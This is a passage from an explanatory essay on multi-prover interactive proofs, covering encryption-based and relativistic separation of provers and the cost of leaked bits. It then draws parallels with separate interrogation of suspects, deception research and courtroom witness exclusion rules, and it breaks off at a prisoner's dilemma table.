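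The method seemed sound because each question is encrypted under a different key. When the server works out one answer, it cannot distinguish the other encrypted questions from encryptions of 0, which it could have made itself, so they should not help it cheat. In 2000, Aiello, Bhatt, Ostrovsky and Rajagopalan used this idea to propose short proofs for every NP statement. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings, but they withdrew it before the conference took place.

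The encryption guarantees that no answer reveals anything about the other questions, but ordinary soundness also requires each answer to come from a fixed table, which the encryption does not guarantee. Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold pointed out this gap in 2004. They used the word "spooky" for correlations that meet the first condition but not the second, after Einstein's description of entanglement as "spooky action at a distance". They did not know whether a server could produce such correlations under encryption.

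### Cheating under encryption

*Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server can do so with some encryption schemes. One of its examples is secure under the learning-with-errors assumption, on which cryptographers also base ordinary homomorphic encryption. It builds on a scheme that lets a server compute any function *f* of two messages encrypted under different keys.

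Decrypting the result takes both keys. Each key gives one number, w₁ or w₂, and we add the two modulo some number *q*. A sum near 0 stands for the bit 0, and a sum near *q*/2 stands for the bit 1. Dodis and colleagues noticed that rounding each number to a bit first, then adding the bits modulo 2, almost always gives the same result. For example, if *q* = 100, w₁ = 37 and w₂ = 14, the sum is 51, which is close to 50 and stands for 1. If we round first, 37 becomes 50 (the bit 1) and 14 becomes 0 (the bit 0), and these bits also add up to 1. The two methods can disagree only if w₁ is very close to 25 or 75.

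The server can therefore return two answers, one under each key. Each answer decrypts to a bit that looks random, but the sum of the two bits has the same parity as *f*(*s*, *t*). To cheat in the triangle game, the server chooses *f* to be 0 if the two vertices are the same and 1 if they are different. The client then finds matching colours for equal vertices and different colours for neighbours, with the probabilities in the table above. Apart from rare rounding errors, the server wins every time, without learning which vertices the client asked about or which colours the server gave.

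Dodis and colleagues carried out this attack on a proof for 3-colouring. Adding more copies of the test does not stop it, because the server can attack each copy separately. They also showed that some encryption schemes prevent spooky correlations altogether, such as schemes in which nobody can turn an encrypted message into a related one. But an honest server could not compute its answers under such a scheme.

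### The Kalai–Raz–Rothblum scheme

Kalai and colleagues kept the encryption and changed the proof system. They proved that the three-step method is sound if the underlying proof is sound against no-signaling provers and against provers who violate the no-signaling condition very slightly.

Suppose a server can get a false claim accepted. We can turn it into a strategy for the original proof by encrypting the provers' questions under new keys, running the server, and decrypting its answers. This strategy wins as often as the server does. If the strategy were signaling, the answers of some group of provers would reveal something about a question outside the group. An attacker could then break the encryption by creating the group's keys itself, replacing the encrypted outside question with the encrypted message it wants to read, running the server, and decrypting only the group's answers. If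 the encryption is secure, this attack must fail, so the strategy is no-signaling or nearly so. The original proof is sound against such strategies, so this one rarely wins.

Extracting the information from the group's answers might take the attacker a very long time, so the 2013 theorems assume the encryption resists attackers with more than polynomial time. Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai later removed this stronger assumption. Their version remains sound even if the server chooses which false claim to try to prove after seeing the encrypted questions.

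For a computation of *T* steps on an input of length *n*, the server's work is polynomial in *T*. The client's work is about *n* times a power of log *T*, plus the work of encryption. For 10¹⁵ steps, log₂ *T* is only about 50. The client and server exchange one message each, and the client can send its message before it decides what to ask the server to compute. Only the client can check the result, because checking requires the secret keys.

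The limit to EXP also applies to this scheme. It can check the result of a computation that the server runs from start to finish, but it does not give the short proofs for every NP statement that Aiello and colleagues had hoped for. In *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents*, Dwork, Naor and Rothblum describe such two-message proofs as elusive despite extensive efforts. Other cryptographic methods cover NP, but they need more messages or stronger assumptions.

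Encryption removes the need for a second prover but relies on the kind of unproven assumption that Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to avoid. A prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, read all the questions and win every time.

### Turning a game for two provers into a test of one machine

A machine that receives all the encrypted questions at once may be able to reach a game's no-signaling value. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, prevent this by sending the questions one after another. Their procedure, called a compiler, turns any game for two isolated provers into a conversation of four messages with one machine:

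1. The verifier sends the first question, *s*, in encrypted form.
2. The machine returns an encrypted answer.
3. The verifier sends the second question, *t*, without encryption.
4. The machine returns its second answer, also without encryption.

The verifier then decrypts the first answer and applies the rules of the game. The machine must give its first answer before it receives *t*, and it never receives *s* unencrypted.

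A classical machine's probability of winning the compiled game is at most negligibly higher than that of two isolated provers winning the original. To prove this, we save the machine's state after the second message. Its replies from that state to every possible *t* form a fixed table. The machine cannot have adapted this table to *s*, because it saw only an encryption of *s*. A table produced from an encrypted dummy question must therefore work almost as well. Two isolated provers can agree on such a table in advance. The second prover answers from it, and the first gives whichever answer to *s* is most likely to win against it.

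This argument fails for a quantum machine, because measurement changes the machine's state and there is no general way to copy that state beforehand, so its possible replies to *t* need not form a table. An honest quantum machine can create an entangled pair in its own memory, perform the first prover's measurement on one particle under encryption, and later perform the second prover's measurement on the other particle without encryption. Mahadev and Brakerski had already designed suitable encryption schemes for quantum computations.

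In the compiled triangle game, a classical machine wins at most about 5/6 of the time, while a quantum machine can win 93.3%. Over 1,000 independent runs, that is about 833 wins against 933, a gap of more than eight standard deviations. A verifier with an ordinary computer can therefore test whether a machine is quantum without having to keep two devices from communicating.

The 2022 paper left open how well a dishonest quantum machine could do. A verifier must know this to check how a quantum machine behaves, as in the self-tests used to prove MIP\* = RE. In 2023, Natarajan and Zhang proved for the CHSH game that no efficient quantum machine can noticeably exceed the value for two entangled provers. *A Computational Tsirelson's Theorem for the Value of Compiled XOR Games* (2024) extended this to all two-prover XOR games. These include the triangle game, so its 93.3% limit also holds for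 dishonest quantum machines, up to a negligible amount.

*A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) covers every two-prover game, but only in the limit of ever stronger encryption. In that limit, the machine's first measurement leaves no trace of *s* that could influence its second answer, so the machine cannot exceed the game's value in the commuting-operator model. For some games, this value is higher than the value for provers with finite entanglement. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) extends the result to any number of provers and notes its main weakness, which is that a limit gives no guarantee for encryption of any particular strength.

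Two other papers from July 2025, *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* and *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games*, worked towards concrete bounds for two-prover games. Both use sequences of increasingly precise upper bounds that a computer can calculate. In September 2025, *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games*, by Baroni, Klep and colleagues, gave quantitative bounds for games with any number of provers.

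## How separation is enforced, and what a small leak costs

Encryption keeps a single machine's answers separate from each other only as long as nobody breaks it. With two provers, a verifier can instead rely on the fact that no message travels faster than light. If the provers are far enough apart and must answer quickly enough, neither can learn the other's question in time to use it. Joe Kilian proposed separating provers this way in 1990, and Adrian Kent used the idea for cryptography in 1999.

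### Answering before light can cross

The verifier must be in two places, so it splits into two verifiers who trust each other, each next to one prover. Suppose they are a distance *d* apart and the first verifier sends its question at time t₁. No signal travels faster than light, so if the second prover's answer reaches the second verifier before t₁ plus the time light needs to travel *d*, it cannot depend on the first prover's question. The verifiers make the same check in the other direction. They need accurate clocks and must know their own positions, but they do not need to know where the provers are.

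Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so it covers 390 m in 1,300 nanoseconds. If both questions go out at time 0 and both answers are back after 840 nanoseconds, the verifiers have 460 nanoseconds to spare and could have been as close as 252 m apart. No two places on Earth are more than about 12,700 km apart in a straight line, which light covers in 42 milliseconds. Distance on Earth therefore cannot isolate provers that need longer than this to answer.

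Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, used this method at 390 m and at 60 m. Their provers were programmable chips that proved they knew a 3-colouring of a graph without revealing it. The protocol simplifies one from Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP*. Before each round, the provers shuffle the three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and split each vertex's colour into two random labels that add up to it modulo 3. Each verifier then sends its prover an edge and a bit, and the bit determines whether the prover must give the first or the second labels of the edge's two ends. The verifiers choose between two tests:

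- In one round out of five, both provers get the same edge but opposite bits. The verifiers add the labels to obtain the two colours, which must differ.
- In the other rounds, the provers get the same bit and edges that share at least one vertex. Their labels for the shared vertex must match.

These tests have the same purpose as the neighbour and same-vertex questions in the triangle game. The verifiers learn nothing about the colouring, because a single label is a random number and the first test reveals only two different colours in a fresh random shuffle.

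The graph had 588 vertices and 1,097 edges. If it had no 3-colouring, provers with only a shared plan would fail each round with probability at least about 1 in 5,500. Their chance of passing all of the roughly 550,000 rounds would be at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The proof took about two seconds at 390 m and one second at 60 m. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 60 m, and each round at that distance took at most 192, so no signal could pass between the provers during a round.

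The chips had too little memory to store a fresh random label for each of the 588 vertices in every round, so Alikhani and colleagues used an error-correcting code to generate the labels from 13 random digits per round. The code keeps the few labels revealed in any round independent. They expect that faster hardware could bring the two stations to within about a metre of each other. A customer at a cash machine could then insert two chips with arms spread, much as Ben-Or and colleagues imagined in 1988.

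Distance can stop provers from exchanging messages during a round, but they can still share entanglement. In 2015, physicists at Delft played the CHSH game using two electrons in diamonds 1.3 km apart, finishing each round before light could travel between them. Earlier experiments had either left time for signals to pass between the particles or failed to detect many of the particles. The Delft experiment closed both loopholes at once. The electrons' measurement results won about 80% of 245 rounds. Devices that share only a plan win at most 75% on average, and would do this well by luck less than 4% of the time.

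Crépeau and Yang (2018) point out in *New Perspectives on Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* that relativity guarantees only that the provers are no-signaling. A verifier that relies only on the speed-of-light limit can therefore check problems in EXP, as described earlier. To check more, it must also assume that the provers cannot produce stronger correlations than quantum mechanics allows.

### Committing with one prover and revealing with the other

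Ben-Or and colleagues used commitments in the zero-knowledge proof for which the 1988 model was created. A commitment hides a bit from the verifier and prevents the provers from changing it, like a sealed envelope.

The provers share a random number *r*, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to a bit *m*, they proceed as follows:

1. The verifier sends the first prover a random bit *u*.
2. The first prover replies with (1 + u) · r + m, modulo 3.
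3. To open the envelope, the second prover tells the verifier *r*, and the verifier works out *m*.

The reply hides *m* because *r* is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The second prover cannot reliably change *m*, because it does not know *u*. Suppose *r* is 1 and the first prover has committed to the bit 0. The verifier then obtains one of these results:

| Second prover claims that *r* is | Result if u = 0 | Result if u = 1 |
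|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2, so the verifier rejects |
| 2 | 2, so the verifier rejects | 1 |

Each lie works for only one value of *u*, so the second prover succeeds half the time. If the provers commit to the same bit twenty times, all twenty lies succeed with probability below one in a million.

The zero-knowledge proof shows that a graph has a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is as hard as any problem in NP. The first prover shuffles the names of the vertices and commits to the shuffle and to a table showing which pairs of vertices have an edge. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the second prover opens everything, and the verifier checks that the table describes the original graph. On tails, the second prover opens only the entries for the edges on the route, and the verifier checks that they form such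 a route. If the graph has no such route, no table passes both checks, so the provers fail about half the time unless they can change a commitment.

If the provers can talk, the first can reveal *u* to the second. The second can then open each commitment as 0 or 1, whichever passes the check, so the proof is worthless.

The same weakness explains why the proof reveals nothing. Someone who plays both provers knows *u*, so they can write a perfectly convincing record of the conversation without knowing a route. The verifier could write such a record itself, so it learns nothing from the real one. Isolation therefore protects the verifier from false claims, but the provers' secret is safe even without it.

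Ben-Or and colleagues extended the method to every statement that has a multi-prover proof. In *Spatial Isolation Implies Zero Knowledge Even in a Quantum World* (2018), Chiesa, Forbes and colleagues proved that every NEXP statement has a two-prover zero-knowledge proof in which the provers cannot cheat even if they share entanglement. They replaced the 1988 commitments with an algebraic version of the sum-check protocol, because commitments of the older kind resemble the CHSH game, in which entanglement helps the players.

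### Cheating without sending a message

The 1988 paper stated its assumption as "no communication" between the provers. Crépeau, Salvail and colleagues (2011), in *Two Provers in Isolation*, showed that this is too weak. They used a simpler commitment in which the provers share a random string *w* of *n* bits and a random bit *d*. All sums are modulo 2:

1. The verifier sends the second prover a random string *r* of *n* bits.
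2. The second prover replies with x = w + d · r.
3. The first prover commits to the bit *b* by announcing z = b + d.
4. To open the commitment, the first prover announces *b* and *w*, and the verifier checks that they fit *x*, *r* and *z*.

In a natural security proof, the first prover can open the commitment as either bit only if it can announce *x* in one case and *x* + *r* in the other. A prover that knew both strings could subtract them to get *r*, which is impossible without communication because only the second prover has seen *r*.

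But the first prover needs only one of the two strings. Suppose the provers share a box that takes a bit from each of them and gives each a random bit back, with the two outputs differing exactly when both inputs are 1. This is the no-signaling strategy that always wins the CHSH game. For each position, the second prover inputs its bit of *r* and sends the output to the verifier as the corresponding bit of *x*. When the first prover later decides how to open the commitment, it inputs 0 at every position to obtain *x*, or 1 at every position to obtain *x + r*. It can't obtain both, so it learns nothing about *r*.

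Nobody knows how to build such a box, but entangled particles can imitate it about 85% of the time. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the verifier tolerates fewer than 200 wrong bits. Entangled provers make about 146 errors whichever way they open the commitment, so they almost always pass. Provers who share only a plan average at least 250 errors over the two openings, so they cannot reliably open it both ways. If the verifier tolerates no errors, entanglement barely helps. Crépeau and colleagues proved for a close variant that the chances of opening the commitment as 0 and as 1 then add up to at most 1 + 2 · 2^(−n/2).

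Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, built a strict commitment of this kind into a proof of 3-colouring. One prover commits to the colours of all vertices, and the other, 300 m away, reveals the colours at the two ends of a random edge. They used a graph the same size as Alikhani and colleagues' and aimed for the same error of e⁻¹⁰⁰, but against entangled provers. The proof took about 220,000 rounds and 0.22 seconds. Every answer arrived within 880 nanoseconds, less than the 1,000 nanoseconds light takes to travel between the provers.

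Alikhani and colleagues suspected that their protocol is also secure against entangled provers but could not prove it, and Weng and colleagues consider the protocol vulnerable. A three-prover version with a proof of security would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would take millennia. The proof by Weng and colleagues also has a gap, because it assumes that cheating provers start each round from a definite, faulty colouring, whereas the entangled provers in the magic square game win without any underlying table.

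### When the verifier carries the message

The verifier could also be the box, because it talks to both provers and can carry information from one into a question to the other. Crépeau and Yang illustrate this in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* with a deliberately absurd protocol. The verifier sends the first prover a secret random string, passes the first prover's reply on to the second, and accepts if the second prover names the secret. The provers can always succeed, because the first prover can reply with the secret. Someone writing a careless proof could conclude that they must almost always fail because they cannot communicate.

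Some published zero-knowledge proofs for NEXP contain a subtler version of this step. To keep the secret safe, the verifier must ask the second prover a question that it has already asked the first. The first prover therefore attaches a secret code to the question, and the verifier carries both to the second prover, who checks the code. The first prover could use the code to send the second a message of its own. Crépeau and Yang say that nobody has fully proved that these proofs are sound, but they do not claim that the proofs are false. Provers separated by distance could not use them, because carrying the question and code from one to the other would take at least as long as light takes to travel between them.

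Crépeau, Salvail and colleagues propose that the verifier label each message it receives with the name of the prover who sent it, and label anything it generates from fresh random bits with both provers' names. The verifier may send a message computed from earlier ones only to provers named on all of the earlier messages' labels. It must also follow the fixed schedule described earlier.

Yang (2013), in *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, found that the NEXP proof by Babai and colleagues satisfies this rule because the verifier generates all its questions from its own coin tosses. The criticism therefore does not affect MIP = NEXP. For zero-knowledge, Yang removed the need for a courier by having each prover encrypt its answer with a key that depends on the question. The verifier then compares the two encrypted answers, which match if the provers received the same question and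 gave the same answer, and otherwise look random. Crépeau and Yang later gave each prover its own verifier and had another verifier read the results at the end. Experiments that separate the provers by distance work the same way.

### The price of a leaked bit

Suppose that isolation is imperfect and the provers exchange *c* bits during the questioning. There are 2ᶜ possible conversations of this length. Two isolated provers can use their shared random bits to pick one of these conversations before the questions arrive, and each can then answer as if it had taken place. With probability 1/2ᶜ, they pick the conversation that the leaking provers would have had, and they then give the same answers. They therefore win at least 1/2ᶜ times as often as the leaking provers. Since isolated provers cannot exceed the value *v* of the game, we have

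value with *c* leaked bits ≤ 2ᶜ · v.

If a prover can also choose whether or when to send a bit, its silence and timing carry information, so the count of possible conversations has to include them. The argument also works for entangled provers if *v* is the entangled value.

In Feige's game, each prover names a prover and a bit. One leaked bit raises the provers' chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, because the first prover can send its bit to the second, and both can then name the first prover and that bit.

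For the triangle game, the bound is 2 · 5/6, which is more than 1, so it rules nothing out. One bit is enough to win every time. Both provers use the table red, blue, red, which loses only when the first prover gets vertex 2 and the second gets vertex 0. The first prover sends 1 if it has vertex 2 and 0 otherwise. The second prover follows the table unless it has vertex 0 and receives 1, in which case it says blue.

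| First prover gets | Bit sent | Second prover gets | Colours must | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | match | red, red |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | match | blue, blue |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | match | red, red |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | differ | red, blue |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | differ | blue, red |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | differ | red, blue |

The same strategy wins on an odd cycle of any length, because a best colouring has only one bad edge and one bit is enough to signal it. An unreliable leak helps the provers less. If the bit gets through in one round out of ten, they win with probability 5/6 + 1/10 · 1/6 = 0.85.

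### Repetition against a leakage budget

If the verifier knows that at most *c* bits can leak during the whole questioning, it can compensate by playing more rounds. Isolated provers win *n* successive rounds of the triangle game with probability at most (5/6)ⁿ, so provers who leak *c* bits in total win them all with probability at most

2ᶜ · (5/6)ⁿ.

Each leaked bit doubles this bound, and about 3.8 extra rounds halve it again. The verifier needs the following numbers of rounds to keep the provers' chance of passing below 1%:

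| Bits leaked in total | Rounds against provers with a plan | Rounds against entangled provers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 67 |
| 10 | 64 | 167 |
| 100 | 406 | 1,067 |

The numbers for entangled provers also hold if the verifier asks all the questions at once, because parallel repetition is perfect for such provers in this game. For other games, the verifier can combine the guessing argument with the parallel repetition theorems described earlier. In 1997, Itzhak Parnafes, Ran Raz and Avi Wigderson used parallel repetition to prove bounds of this kind for players who exchange a limited number of bits. Ben-Or and colleagues had already allowed for some leakage in 1988. One part of their general zero-knowledge proof stays secure as long as the provers exchange fewer than *K* bits, where the parties agree on *K* beforehand.

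This protection requires a limit on leaked bits that does not grow with the number of rounds. If one bit leaks in every round, the provers can win every round of the triangle game. When the verifier asks all the questions at once, the provers need less than one bit per copy of the game. They can share a long random list in which each entry specifies, for every copy, which edge of the triangle will be the bad one. The first prover looks for an entry whose bad edges would not cause a loss on any of the questions it received, and sends the second prover the entry's number. A random entry is safe in each copy with probability 2/3, so for 100 copies about one entry in 4 × 10¹⁷ is safe in all of them. A 62-bit number is almost always enough to identify such an entry, and the provers then win all 100 copies.

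In the NEXP proof, a question to the second prover may be about 2,000 bits long if the table has 100-bit names and the field has a million elements. If the second prover can forward its question to the first and receive a 20-bit answer, it can always repeat what the first prover told the verifier, so the cross-check detects no cheating. An optical link like those in Alikhani and colleagues' experiment carries 2,000 bits in less than a microsecond.

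If the two provers can communicate without limit, they can act as a single prover, and no number of rounds can make up for this. The verifier can then check only problems in PSPACE, and only with a single-prover protocol.

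## Separate interrogation of suspects and exclusion of witnesses

People questioned suspects and witnesses separately long before anyone proved theorems about the practice. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders threaten to accuse Susanna, a married woman, of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses, and they testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree in her husband's garden. The assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel then separates the elders and asks each what kind of tree it was. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak. The assembly spares Susanna and executes the elders.

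The elders had agreed on the details they expected to give, such as the place and the young man. They had no reason to agree on the kind of tree, because their accusation didn't depend on it. Honest witnesses could have answered without preparing, because they would have seen the tree when they saw the couple. The question also had many possible answers. If the garden had five kinds of tree and each elder picked one at random, they would name the same one a fifth of the time, compared with half the time for a yes-or-no question.

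The provers in a formal proof can agree beforehand on an answer to every possible question, so they never make the elders' mistake. Human liars prepare far fewer answers, and an interrogator can catch them by asking each about a detail they didn't agree on.

But the assembly treated a single mismatch as proof of lying, even though honest witnesses can also disagree about a tree. One of them may not know a mastic from an oak, or may have been looking at the couple instead. Honest provers in a formal proof can always give matching answers, but honest people can't always do so. Psychologists have measured how often their accounts differ.

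### Rehearsed liars and honest witnesses

Early experiments suggested that liars' stories can match more closely than honest people's, although police officers and lay people commonly believe that matching stories are true and conflicting stories are false. In 1994, the Dutch psychologists Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs of people to the zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. When they questioned everyone individually, the lying partners agreed with each other more than the honest partners did.

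In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) also found that lying partners' alibis matched each other better than honest partners' did. Ten pairs had lunch together, and ten pairs only agreed to say that they had. Interrogators questioned each person twice. Liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent from one interrogation to the next, but the truth-tellers added more new details the second time.

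Granhag and Strömwall explain such results by suggesting that liars repeat a prepared story, while truth-tellers reconstruct an event from memory. A memory gains, loses and changes details each time someone recalls it, and two people at the same lunch notice different things. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of groups who lied or told the truth. Lying groups usually prepare a joint alibi, keep it simple, and answer vaguely to avoid contradicting one another. Truth-tellers tend to think preparation is unnecessary because they expect the interviewer to see that they are honest.

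Some real groups prepare thoroughly for interrogation. Vernham and colleagues describe an al-Qaeda manual, which police found in Manchester in 2000, with instructions for members to practise answers to a list of expected questions and keep to the cover story even when interrogators show them evidence against it.

Agreement between two people who have had time to talk is therefore weak evidence that they are honest. In experiments, observers who used consistency to judge whether pairs of adults were telling the truth were right between 52.5% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Granhag told Science Norway, a news site, that courts nevertheless often choose the most consistent story, and that liars who stick to a single version often get away with it.

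Honest pairs sometimes agree more than lying pairs. Strömwall and Granhag arranged for pairs of children aged 12 and 13 to meet an unknown man, and asked other pairs to imagine and discuss such a meeting. The honest pairs agreed more. A study of children aged 8 to 10 had the same result. Children may be less aware than adults that matching stories sound credible, and less able to keep to an agreed version.

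Results also depend on what a researcher counts as consistency. If one diner mentions the soup and the waiter, and the other mentions the music and the bill, their accounts do not overlap, but they do not contradict each other. Sakrisvold (2022), in *Come Lie with Me*, points out that most experiments measure overlap. When Sakrisvold asked people to judge written statements, contradictions made the statements less believable, but low overlap did not. Honest pairs may therefore do better with real judges than their low overlap would suggest.

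*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pooled 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. It measured the gap between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations, a unit that makes different studies comparable:

| What the researchers compared | How much less consistent liars were |
|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 |
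| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 |

The figure of 0.39 for groups is inconclusive, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four if liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent. Only the comparison with independent evidence gave a large and clear difference. This comparison serves the same purpose as the neighbour questions in the triangle game, since it tests the agreed story itself and not merely whether both partners remember it.

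### Questions the liars did not prepare for

If lying pairs do well because they rehearse, an interviewer can ask about things they did not rehearse. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this with pairs who had eaten together in a restaurant and pairs who falsely claimed they had. The interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with predictable questions, such as what they had done there. The interviewer then asked about space and time: where the two had sat in relation to the front door, where the closest other diners were, and in what order they had discussed their topics. Finally, each person drew the restaurant's layout.

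Lying and honest pairs agreed equally well on the expected questions, but the liars contradicted each other more on the unexpected ones. The table below shows how many pairs Vrij and colleagues could classify correctly by comparing the partners' answers. The last two columns apply those rates to 1,000 pairs, 100 of them lying.

| Task | Honest pairs classified correctly | Lying pairs classified correctly | Liars flagged | Honest pairs flagged |
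|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | 60% | 80% | 80 | 360 |
| Drawing | 80% | 75% | 75 | 180 |

A reader of the law firm Bennett & Bennett's blog (2009) pointed out that such a test can mislead badly when liars are rare. Of the 440 pairs that fail the spatial questions, 82% are honest. The drawings do better, but most pairs that fail them are also honest.

In the terms used for formal proofs, the drawing test has a completeness of 80%, and these liars passed it 25% of the time. The soundness error may be higher, because it is the pass rate of the best possible liars, who might have studied the restaurant's floor plan.

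Repetition is less useful here than in a formal proof, because honest people sometimes fail. If an investigator suspects only pairs who fail both the spatial questions and the drawing, and the two results are independent, the investigator flags 60 of the 100 lying pairs and 72 of the 900 honest ones. This is an improvement, but the results are probably not independent, since two people who paid little attention to the room are likely to fail both tests.

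A good question must also concern something that honest people remember. Sakrisvold compared suspects' statements with those of their alibi witnesses and found that both honest and lying pairs agreed less on inconspicuous details, but the honest pairs' agreement fell considerably more. A question about the colour of the napkins may surprise the liars but reduce the honest pair's agreement more. Vrij and colleagues therefore recommend unexpected questions about central topics. Asking two friends where they sat is better than asking about the napkins, because both of them experienced the seating for the whole meal.

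Separating suspects loses its advantage if they learn the questions in advance. A police interviewer with a short list of favourite questions therefore has to keep that list secret, unlike a verifier that chooses its questions at random.

Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether interviewers can use the method while talking to a suspect. Sixty students crossed a university campus to fetch coloured box files from another building, and sixty others pretended to have done so. Ten trained interviewers asked them expected questions, unexpected questions about how they had planned the task, or unexpected questions about space and time. The unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance. People who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been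 unexpected, especially when they were about space and time.

These interviewers questioned each student alone and had no partner's account to compare. Their failure does not contradict the results for pairs, but it suggests that surprise does little to expose a liar on the spot and that someone has to compare the answers afterwards.

Investigators can also make it harder for liars to coordinate by holding back evidence. Vernham and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers questioned groups of three suspects individually about a theft. When interviewers revealed their evidence at the start, guilty groups were about as consistent as innocent ones. When they revealed it late or piece by piece, the guilty suspects contradicted one another more. A liar faced with unexpected evidence has to change the story without knowing how the others will change theirs.

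### When honest witnesses talk to each other

Separation also matters when nobody intends to lie. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with some details the other lacked. Some pairs discussed what they had seen, and others did not. Everyone then recalled the event individually. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

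Later experiments found the same effect in other conditions. In *The intoxicated co-witness* (Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues, 2021), sober and drunk pairs who had discussed the event recalled more misleading details than people who had recalled it alone. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024) moved the discussion online and used films that differed in details such as whether a thief's cap was red or black.

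Such witnesses agree sincerely, but their agreement is weak evidence because one is repeating the other. Honest provers in a formal proof can confer beforehand without harm, but an investigator wants two independent observations from human witnesses and gets only one if they confer.

Discussion between witnesses can also improve testimony. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes interviews in which pairs of witnesses made fewer errors together because they corrected each other. The earlier studies were unlikely to find this benefit because they showed the partners different videos, so some of the details one witness took from the other were bound to be wrong. A joint interview may help an investigator who needs the fullest account, but only after each witness has given an account separately.

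Joint questioning can also expose liars. Scientific American's *Group Interrogation Reveals Liars* describes an experiment in which more than 40 pairs faced an interviewer together. Half the pairs had stolen £10 on instruction and had to deny it. The honest pairs interrupted each other four times as often as the lying pairs and were much more likely to correct or add to what the other said. British immigration officers sometimes interview couples together when they suspect a sham marriage. Interviewers who question people jointly can't compare independent answers, but they can observe how two people remember something together.

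### Keeping witnesses out of the courtroom

Courts separate witnesses to stop liars from fitting their testimony to what others have said and to keep honest witnesses from being influenced by it. In US federal trials, Rule 615 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (Counsel Stack) requires the judge to exclude witnesses from the courtroom if either side asks, so that they cannot hear one another testify. The judge may also exclude them without a request.

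The rule has four exceptions. A judge cannot use it to exclude

- a party to the case who is a person, such as the defendant in a criminal trial;
- one officer or employee who represents a company or other organisation;
- anyone whose presence is essential to a party's case, which may include an expert who advises the lawyers;
- anyone whom a statute allows to attend, as federal law generally allows victims of crime.

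The first exception is a large one, because it lets a defendant listen to every prosecution witness before testifying. The court cannot prevent this, because the defendant has a right to be present. In *Portuondo v. Agard* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to point out this opportunity to the jury.

Witnesses sent out of the courtroom can still read a transcript or call someone who was inside. Federal courts disagreed about whether an ordinary exclusion order also forbade this, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. Since 1 December 2023, the federal rule has made clear that such an order only keeps witnesses out of the courtroom. The judge may also order others not to pass testimony on to excluded witnesses, and order the witnesses not to seek it out.

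Streaming and social media make the second order hard to obey. An article from IADC, an association of defence lawyers, contrasts the 1995 O. J. Simpson trial, when a witness could follow testimony on television or in newspapers, with Johnny Depp's defamation suit against Amber Heard. A witness in the Depp case could watch on a phone anywhere, and news and video apps promoted clips to people who had not looked for them.

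The Supreme Court held in *Holder v. United States* (1893) that a witness who disobeys an exclusion order is not automatically disqualified. The judge can punish the witness for contempt and let the lawyers tell the jury about the breach, so that the jury can give the testimony less weight. In some circumstances the judge may exclude the testimony, as a Virginia state judge did in the Depp case after one of Depp's witnesses admitted having seen clips of the trial. Judges often prefer a milder remedy, because excluding a witness can deprive a blameless party of important evidence. None of these measures restores the witness's memory to what it was before the breach, whereas a verifier that discovers a leak can discard the round and ask new questions.

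Section 58 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires courts to examine witnesses one at a time, in the absence of those who have yet to testify, even if no one requests it. A witness who hears earlier testimony by mistake can still testify, but the judges take the mistake into account when they weigh the evidence. Defendants are present while witnesses testify, but those who wish to speak normally do so first, which gives them less opportunity to fit their accounts to the testimony. They may still know much of the evidence beforehand, since their lawyers can read the case file.

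In both countries the courtroom rule takes effect only at trial, often months after the event. Like the isolation of provers, it doesn't prevent witnesses from telling a story they have already rehearsed, or from repeating a detail that one of them picked up from another at the scene. Police have to separate witnesses much earlier to prevent that.

### Offering each suspect a deal

Police also separate suspects for a purpose that has nothing to do with comparing stories. They can offer each one a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Game theorists call the resulting choice the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two suspects faces these prison terms:

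| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Suspect confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

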